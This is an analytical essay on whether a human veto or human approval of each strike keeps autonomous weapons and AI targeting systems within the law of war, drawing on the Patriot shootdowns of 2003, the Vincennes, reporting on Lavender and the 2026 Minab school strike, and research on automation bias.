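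The veto works better if the supervisor reviews the most doubtful targets. Suppose the weapon sends the supervisor the target it classifies with the least confidence in each group of four, and all 40 civilian targets are among them. The supervisor would catch 28 of the 40, so the weapon would strike 12 civilian targets instead of 33, along with all 360 lawful ones. This assumes that the weapon's confidence is low whenever its classification is wrong, but the classifiers that accepted unfamiliar aircraft with high confidence show that this is not always so.

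It also matters who decided that the targets should arrive four at a time. An enemy firing missiles in salvos makes that decision itself, but a commander hunting for lorries can often slow the weapon down or use fewer weapons. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon, such as one that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, cannot itself justify skipping precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. By the same reasoning, a commander who could have sent the supervisor one target at a time cannot excuse the 30 uninspected mistakes by saying that the supervisor was too busy.

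### Who answers for a veto not used

Suppose one of the 33 civilian targets was a bus full of passengers that the weapon mistook for a tank, an example from Bo. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a warring party is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so the state must answer for any breach. It is harder to find a person who has committed a crime.

Breaking Article 57 is not in itself a war crime. Bo points out that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to fail to verify a target or suspend an attack. Both treaties define their crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an unlawful attack. If a supervisor only failed to press a button, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the doctrine of commission by omission, which treats failing to prevent harm as equivalent to causing it when the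 person had a legal duty to act.

Most national legal systems accept this doctrine. Bo (2020) explains in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it applies to guarantors, people who must protect others from dangers under their control. The danger can come from a thing, such as an autonomous weapon. On this approach, Article 57 gives the supervisor this duty, usually through a national law or military manual that implements the article.

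International courts may be more demanding. According to *Bystanders to Evil*, an article on the case law of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a person commits a crime by omission only if they violate a duty imposed by criminal law. But a duty under international humanitarian law is enough for aiding and abetting by omission. That rule would be of little use in the bus case, because aiding and abetting requires someone else to commit a crime, and the weapon cannot commit one.

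Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general equivalent. Its negotiators deleted a draft provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. Commission by omission also seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. The Protocol's crime of attacking civilians meets this condition because it requires death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute's version consists of directing the attack, whatever the result.

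The supervisor must also have been able to act. Bo quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who hold that the test is whether a person has the "practical possibility to take precautions" and the necessary knowledge of the risks, whatever their formal authority. The supervisor of the 400 targets could have prevented the 30 uninspected mistakes only by also stopping 270 lawful strikes, without knowing which were which. A prosecutor could still argue that a supervisor who knew the weapon was wrong one time in ten should have switched it off. The charge would be very weak if it concerned only a single bus that was on the screen for two seconds.

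Even with a duty and the ability to act, the supervisor's state of mind may rule out a conviction. Take three supervisors who each let the weapon hit the bus:

- One recognises the bus and lets the weapon continue, knowing that it will almost certainly kill the passengers. Both treaties cover this.
- Another thinks that the vehicle may well be a bus but decides to take the risk. This is recklessness. Courts have treated it as enough for the Protocol's requirement that the attacker act "wilfully", but the International Criminal Court's current reading of the Rome Statute appears to exclude it.
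- The last is watching another target and does not notice the bus. At worst this is negligence, which is not enough under either treaty.

Bo expects most failures to stop autonomous weapons to be reckless or negligent, and the law is weakest in such cases. The legal scholar Knut Dörmann, whom Bo cites, thinks that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it is evidence of an intent to attack civilians. Recklessness may also be difficult to prove. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that the unpredictability of modern AI gives users more opportunities to remain ignorant of the risks, even after the weapon has harmed civilians.

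If the weapon was hitting tanks and buses indiscriminately, another difficulty is that neither treaty has a separate war crime covering every indiscriminate attack. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Criminal Court have prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians, but Bo considers this an awkward fit. Someone who fires without distinguishing between targets has usually risked civilians' lives without setting out to kill them.

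Command responsibility is the obvious basis for holding the commander liable, because it makes commanders criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* quotes the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who stresses that commanders are liable for their own omissions, not simply because their subordinates are liable. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he should have known about the crimes, but a subordinate must have committed one. Courts have so far applied the doctrine to human subordinates, and Bo doubts that it extends to weapons. If the supervisor who missed the bus committed no crime, the doctrine does not make the commander responsible for one.

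A prosecutor might do better to look at what the commander did personally. The commander chose to use the weapon on a road with buses, gave it one supervisor, and perhaps decided how quickly it would propose targets. These are acts, so the prosecutor does not need a doctrine of omission. The first day's 33 civilian targets among 393 strikes may shock the commander, but a commander who reads the report and sends the weapon out unchanged the next morning can be almost certain that it will hit more civilians. Bo writes that virtual certainty of civilian deaths satisfies the mental element under both treaties. It is less clear whether a court would accept a statistical certainty that some of the next 400 targets will be civilian when the commander cannot say which ones.

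Heller also uses the comparison with human soldiers to play down the worry about an accountability gap. The comparison is fair for an honest mistake, since a pilot who reasonably takes a bus for a troop carrier is not a war criminal either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to Heller that the problem is the difficulty of attributing crimes to people who have little or no control over the weapon. A court can at least ask the pilot what he saw and why he fired, but the supervisor of the 400 targets could not answer either question for 300 of them.

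A veto can therefore reduce the gap, but only for strikes that the supervisor was in a position to judge. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) argues that, in at least some situations, a court should convict someone for failing to stop a weapon only after establishing that the person was able to supervise it, intervene and stop the attack. Without that requirement, an army could put a junior soldier in front of a screen that nobody could keep up with and blame the soldier for whatever the weapon hit.

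## Whether supervisors can use a veto in time

Under Bo's test, a court would have to ask whether the person at the screen could really have stopped the strike. Most of the public evidence on this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised automatic weapons since the 1980s. In two incidents in 2003, American Patriot missiles killed British and American airmen. The rule on doubt did not protect the airmen, who were not civilians, but the crews faced the problem that rule addresses. They had to judge quickly, and on poor information, whether a machine had identified its target correctly.

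### What a supervisor needs

To stop a mistaken strike, a supervisor has to notice that the weapon has picked a target, and needs information about the target that does not come from the weapon and time to use it. The supervisor also has to understand the system well enough to know when it is likely to be wrong, and needs a working link to it and the authority to stop it. The veto fails if any of these six conditions is not met. If each were met 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would be met only 53 per cent of the time.

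Supervisors find it hard to notice when a veto is needed because these weapons do nothing for most of a shift. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) quotes an American general who described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for long periods in which nothing unusual happens.

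Information can fail to reach the supervisor even when the machine has it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued for such an indicator during the system's development.

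In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) relates the Iranian account. Headquarters had warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. He tried to get permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to interpret the data, and he fired. It is unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think the mistake points to manual mode, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the human made the error, but a supervisor with a veto would have had the same ten seconds to decide and the same communications failure.

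Supervisors need more than a stop button to have authority over a weapon. A crew may be free to overrule the machine but have learned from its commanders that it should not, which is roughly what happened with the Patriot missile system.

### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Its operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode (human in the loop), but can only veto launches in automatic mode (human on the loop).

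Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode suited Safeguard because there was little at that altitude to mistake for a missile and a very good reason to fire. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Its software handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and in automatic mode it gave operators few chances to influence its decisions. The Army initially instructed operators not to use that mode.

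The Army changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for a crew to manage each step of an interception. Officials claimed that the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel, but a congressional report that Bode and Watts cite found that it had downed fewer than 9 per cent. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, but the Army instead reduced its crews' training and experience.

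### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the object an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

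The British inquiry found that many things had gone wrong together:

- The Patriot's software used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world and not on what Iraq had. The descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, of which its crew knew nothing.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
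- The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms.

The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

The friend-or-foe query gave the crew very little independent evidence, because the Patriot's software already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Waiting would have been a better check. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is frightening for people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

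Sources conflict on whether this was a failure to veto. Bode and Watts write that the Army used the Patriot in automatic mode during the war. A letter in Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots*, from someone who had helped assess the shootdowns, attributes both of them to that mode. According to the British account, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. If that is accurate, a person approved the strike on the Tornado, and requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft.

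US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode so that it would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, they required human approval to fire a weapon that would otherwise fire unless someone objected.

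The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings on the shooting down of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq on 2 April. The jet was flying back to its aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided that the missile was aimed at it. The two reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Nathan White.

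Hawley describes the order differently. By his account, electromagnetic interference had made the radars show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired at once. When the interceptor arrived, it searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

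The two accounts may describe the same order, since in that mode an order to get ready was an order to fire. If so, the safeguard failed because the man whose approval it required did not realise he was giving it. The second report was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce these false tracks, so interference between the batteries may have misled both, in which case the second report added little to the first.

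An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so. Hawley thought the board's conclusions were unfair and attributed them to hindsight, because the crews had followed their Army training. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy battery and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

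### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's record against missiles in the war a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same skies, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board thought a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. It recommended more operator control.

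The same events give two very different error rates for the Patriot. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 missions, but two of the 11 targets it fired on were friendly, or 18 per cent. The second is the relevant rate for a supervisor, who has to decide whether to trust the system's classification after it has identified a target as hostile.

These weaknesses were already known. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the friend-or-foe system, which had performed badly in many training exercises. According to Ding, operational tests had also shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, since they would still have had very little time and information to override the system. He blames a software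 procurement process in which operators don't try the software until it is too late to redesign it.

Soon after the war, the Army improved the Patriot's communications and identification software (U.S. Army, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2004). During the war, the Air Force had taken away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision largely removed the Patriot from the war. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017. By then instructors also taught crews to question the system's identifications, but the training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In tests that departed from the script, crews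 still made mistakes like those of 2003.

### Experiments on consent and exception

Researchers call in-the-loop control "management by consent" and on-the-loop control "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared them in a 2002 paper in the journal *Presence*. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. Some received computer advice that was always right and others received advice that was right 95 per cent of the time, without being told which. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with management by exception or fully manual control. But the sample was tiny, and the participants were not under fire.

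Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may explain part of that advantage. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer that was usually right about when something needed attention. When the computer failed to flag a problem, the people relying on it missed the problem about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for people without a computer. Most of those with the computer also followed its advice when it was wrong, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. A supervisor with a veto is in much the same position, since the weapon does not warn of its mistakes.

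Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to military systems in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She advised against high levels of automation in fast-changing settings such as military command, where no decision aid can be perfectly reliable. She was judging the technology of 2004, and software has improved greatly since. But that improvement can make automation bias worse, because people who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it.

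In the largest recent experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, and some could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives its supervisors only a short course might therefore move them from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they were taking advice rather than stopping a weapon.

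Published experiments that compare a veto with required approval, using trained crews and current AI, seem rare. The next best evidence comes from how different services have used similar systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. It concludes that training and doctrine can create or reduce automation bias, but that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress. In December 2024 a US Navy cruiser shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the ship had mistaken the jet for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both airmen ejected safely.

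### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that such failures have changed what governments regard as human control. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, a job that was minimal yet impossibly complex. Armed forces adjusted their procedures after the disasters but kept adding automation. Bode and Watts believe that states have thus come to accept a nominal human role as normal without debating it, and that this could undermine any treaty that requires "meaningful human control".

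Hawley's experience supports part of this. Rules had long required "positive human control" over systems like the Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined the term. He found that developers and users considered the requirement met by little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

One objection is that supervised air defence has worked for decades in a narrow task. At least 89 armed forces use such systems. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. Hawley himself accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators could be overwhelmed if they insisted on controlling each engagement. The Air Force's response in 2003 gave humans more control but made the weapon less useful, which also counts against the idea of a steadily falling standard.

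This reply is right about the weapons but less informative about the veto. When the Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, it had identified its targets correctly, so a supervisor had nothing to stop. Such successes show that the software was suited to the task. To learn whether supervision works, we would need to know how often the machine was wrong and how often somebody stopped it in time, and armed forces rarely publish either number. The public record could also make supervision look less effective than it is, since a successful veto leaves no wreckage to investigate.

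Even a good record in narrow tasks would tell us little about broader ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal force, argues that the urgent change is that modern AI is spreading into a wider range of operations than earlier, more tightly bounded systems handled. A Patriot supervisor knows that most missiles fly differently from most aircraft, but someone supervising a weapon that hunts for requisitioned lorries has no similar way to tell them from civilian ones.

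### Many weapons and lost links

An attacker can also use many weapons at once. Suppose that a supervisor needs 15 seconds to check a target, and that each weapon strikes 20 seconds after it finds one. With ten weapons that each find a target every five minutes, the supervisor would be busy only half the time if the finds were evenly spaced in time. But a swarm sent against a column of vehicles tends to find them all at about the same time, and the supervisor can then check only one of the ten targets before the weapons strike. A staffing plan based on the average workload would not account for this.

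Weapons in a swarm may also run the same software, in which case they will tend to make the same mistake at the same time. If one mistakes a type of bus for a troop carrier, the others probably will too, and their agreement may reassure the supervisor, as the agreement of the two batteries did in 2003. A control that stops every weapon at once would help, since the supervisor would need to recognise only one bus to stop the strikes on all of them. But it would also stop the lawful strikes, so a supervisor who is uneasy but not sure there has been a mistake may hesitate to use it.

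Supervision also depends on working communications. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) listed jammed communications among the problems behind the shootdowns, and the Iranian crew in 2020 could not reach its headquarters. With a distant drone, jamming can stop the supervisor's veto from reaching the weapon. Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should break it off or request further human input, but a jammed link rules out the second option.

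An enemy can use a jammer to disable a weapon that stops when it loses its link to the supervisor. If the weapon is designed to carry on without the link, jamming removes the supervisor's veto. An army that wants autonomy because the enemy jams its drones will be tempted to let them carry on, and Russia's V2U attack drone suggests that armies already face this temptation.

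## What human approval before each strike adds

A weapon that needs a person's approval to fire does not strike a target that nobody has looked at. In form, required approval therefore fits the rule on doubt better than a veto, which reverses the rule's default by letting a strike go ahead unless someone stops it.

Human approval can resolve doubt about a target only if the person approving has evidence besides the machine's recommendation, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to refuse. The judges in Galić asked whether a reasonable person with the attacker's information could have believed the target to be lawful. An approver who never looked at the evidence has no basis for that belief, even if they feel no doubt.

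In the earlier example of 400 targets, required approval led to strikes on only 3 civilian targets, compared with 33 under a veto, because the supervisor approved only targets they had inspected. Suppose the commander expects a quick yes or no on every target, and the supervisor also approves the 300 uninspected ones. The weapon then hits the 30 civilian targets among those 300 and the 3 that the supervisor inspected and misjudged, for the same total of 33 as under a veto.

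### Weapons that wait and software that recommends

A weapon that waits for approval has already found something to strike and will strike it once a person agrees. A decision-support system is software that sifts information and recommends targets, or ways of attacking them, but does not fire anything itself. Khachatryan explains in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that nothing normally happens until a commander or operator approves the recommendation. People then choose a weapon, which may be an ordinary bomb.

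The duty to verify, the rule on doubt and proportionality apply under both arrangements. The practical differences affect how people can comply with them.

| | Weapon that waits for approval | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | A strike on something the weapon has detected | A recommendation, such as a name or a building on a list |
| What carries out the strike | The same weapon, usually at once | A separate weapon, sometimes days later |
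| What people must verify | That this particular object is a lawful target | That the recommendation is sound and still current, and that the weapon is aimed at the right target |
| Legal review of new weapons | Required | Less settled |

The last row refers to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It is less obvious that the article covers software that only recommends targets, because such software injures nobody by itself. Khachatryan wants recurring legal reviews of every military AI system. Even without a formal review, an army has to find out how often its software is wrong, because officers cannot verify a target from a source if they cannot judge its reliability.

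Decision support usually leaves more time for checking between the recommendation and the strike. It also leaves more time for the information to go out of date, and for several people to approve the same file, each assuming that someone else has checked it. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) describes how the debate over military AI has widened from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. Critics argue that automation bias can make human control over these systems nominal.

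### The Vincennes

The captain of the USS Vincennes approved the strike that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship, because his crew had told him so.

The crew of the Vincennes told the captain that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, and the ship's display had no indicator that would have shown the mistake. The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but a crew member reported a military one. The Navy's inquiry thought the military code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground in Iran. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

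According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Ding puts more weight on the display. Either way, the captain could have withheld approval but apparently saw no reason to, because the crew's mistakes were reported to him as facts and he had no independent view of the aircraft. A second altitude reading, compared calmly with the one before, would have contradicted what he had heard.

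### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army had reportedly used to list tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. According to the magazine's findings, which Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike and often confirmed only that the target was a man. They knew that the system made mistakes, which the magazine put at about one case in ten. One officer said that he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp.

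Checking the target's sex could catch some mistakes, since the armed groups' fighters were men, but only those where the name belonged to a woman. Suppose Lavender produced 1,000 names, of which 100 were wrong, and 20 of the wrong names belonged to women, perhaps because fighters had given their phones to their wives. The officers would remove those 20 and approve the other 80 wrong names, which might include a teacher who shared a fighter's name. The share of mistakes would fall from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

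The army denied the magazine's central claim. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that attacking it was lawful. This account is hard to reconcile with the magazine's description of the software. The 20-second figure fits it more easily, because an order to examine every target does not establish how long analysts spent on each one.

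Later in 2024 Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza, including Lavender, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That supports the worry about wrong names but does not confirm how long officers spent reviewing them. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch was still citing the magazine's anonymous officers for the 20-second figure. The army does not appear to have published review times or error rates that would settle the matter.

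If the officers' account is right, they had little more time than the Iranian missile crew who shot down an airliner in 2020. That crew believed a cruise missile was approaching, but nothing comparable forced the army to review names so quickly. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 10,000 names in about 56 hours, and six officers could have spent two minutes on each name in the same time. Some strikes may have been urgent because the target was about to move, but that would not explain why 20 seconds was routine for tens of thousands of people.

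### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll at at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

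The US campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that the system helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

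The Pentagon had published no findings about the school by 26 November, according to O'Connor. A US official told CNN that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command, which runs the war, in April, and that the delay came from a need to examine the failures further (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). In early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Bloomberg then reported that the defense secretary's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

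Accounts of the cause therefore come mostly from unnamed officials. They broadly agree that the United States hit the school and that its information about the site was years out of date. Outsiders can check part of this. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that separate entrances appeared at the site between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

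The reports give two explanations of why nobody corrected the target list:

- An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded it in a system that did not communicate with the main one, so the people choosing targets missed the note. The Decoder attributes this to the Los Angeles Times. Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon in July why it had kept revalidating the school as a military target after the analyst's warning (Kaine (2026) was relying on press reports too).
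- Senior commanders knew from warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to Cohen's sources.

Both could be true, since commanders may have overridden a general warning about old intelligence without ever seeing the note about this building.

AI's role is much less certain. Semafor's sources blamed human analysts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI was at fault, and that Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven, does not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

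Bloomberg's investigation named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old images and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do in this case. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature for re-checking the intelligence behind a target. (These details come from Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than the reporting it summarises.)

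If the reports are right, the missile hit the target the planners intended, and the failure came earlier, when people should have checked whether their file was still accurate. An approver who saw only that file would have had little reason to doubt it, but commanders who had read a warning that the intelligence was old had more reason. Article 52(3) expressly presumes that a school is civilian, and the Pentagon's manual has required a similar presumption since 2023.

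Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published less than two weeks after the strike, argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is persuasive on the facts reported so far. The United States and its ally chose when to start the war, and intelligence agencies routinely compare old satellite images with new ones. Whether any commander personally broke the law depends on what that commander knew, and the Pentagon has not released the evidence needed to establish this.

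### Speed and scale

Armies value AI targeting systems because they produce many targets quickly. In a June 2026 briefing for UN talks in Geneva on military AI, Human Rights Watch argues more broadly that attacks at such speed and scale can make it difficult or impossible for people to verify targets and assess the harm to civilians.

Human Rights Watch argues that an army which chooses a method of attack that leaves no time for checks cannot excuse itself by saying it did everything feasible in the time it had. Human Rights Watch makes this argument about software that leaves the final decision to people, and the ICRC makes a similar one about weapons that strike too fast for anyone to intervene.

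The legal point seems right, at least when the army chose the pace, unlike a crew facing a salvo of missiles. It is harder to show how often speed has prevented proper checks. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from that figure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and the initial strikes used lists drawn up before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, but he gives no measurements.

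If Maven assembles in minutes a file that used to take hours, staff could also spend the saved hours looking for reasons not to strike. Whether they do depends on how many targets the commander wants. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, which is much broader than its argument about time requires. A minimum review time, or a limit on the number of targets per reviewer, would address the lack of time more directly.

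Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a human or a machine decides. American strikes on Iran were continuing in early July, but Cohen's sources said analysts had still not begun the usual in-depth review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike. A US official said the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace that review. Cohen's sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, so that information could do little to help the people approving the next strikes.

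### A hurried approval and a well-prepared veto

A commander might use a weapon that finds and attacks enemy radars over a stretch of open sea. Before activating it, the commander would confirm that no civilian vessels are in the area and that no civilian or friendly radar there resembles the enemy's. The weapon would stay within that area for an hour while a supervisor, who could veto a strike, watched for new arrivals.

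| Case | Human role | What people relied on | What they failed to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Approval | Spoken reports from the crew | Whether the aircraft was climbing |
| Lavender, as reported | Approval | The software's list and a check of the target's sex | Whether the man was a fighter |
| Minab, as reported | Approval | An old target file | Whether the building was still military |
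| Radar-hunting weapon at sea | Veto | A survey of the area before activation, then monitoring | Which radar the weapon would strike |

Nobody approves the individual strikes at sea, but the people involved have done more to verify the targets than the officers in +972's account did. They have good grounds for thinking that any radar the weapon could hit is an enemy one, even though they do not know which one it will hit. The officers using Lavender knew the name of each man they approved as a target but, if the report is accurate, almost nothing about whether he was a fighter.

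The veto does better in this comparison only because the sea is empty. If a fishing boat with a similar radar enters the area and the supervisor does not notice, the weapon may attack it. If the weapon needed approval for each strike, a supervisor who looked at the target before approving would have another chance to spot the boat. An army could combine this kind of approval with the same survey of the area, but strikes would be slower and the weapon would stop working when the enemy jammed its link.

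### A decision and a responsible person

Khachatryan defends explicit approval even when time is short. Algorithms cannot form intent or stand trial, so there should always be "a human face and a human name" at the end of the chain. He wants armies to record who was responsible for each stage, from collecting the data to approving the strike, so that investigators could trace a fault years later. The deliberation he asks for varies with the type of operation. Armies could authorise defensive systems in advance within tight limits of place and time, urgent operations would need quick but explicit approval, and strategic strikes would need a full review.

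Criminal law partly supports this view. Approving a strike is an act, so a prosecutor would not have to rely on the uncertain law of liability for omissions. An investigator can also ask an approver what he saw and why he agreed, even if the approver had only 20 seconds to decide. But an approver who honestly trusted a bad target file has probably committed no crime, and those most at fault may be the people who let the file go out of date or set the pace of approvals. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings on what went wrong, although according to the official account a human made the final decision.

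Approval may also have value apart from preventing mistakes. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier can spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, whereas an autonomous weapon systematically uses all the force the law allows. They consider this freedom to refrain essential to human dignity, so they would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons followed the law better than people do.

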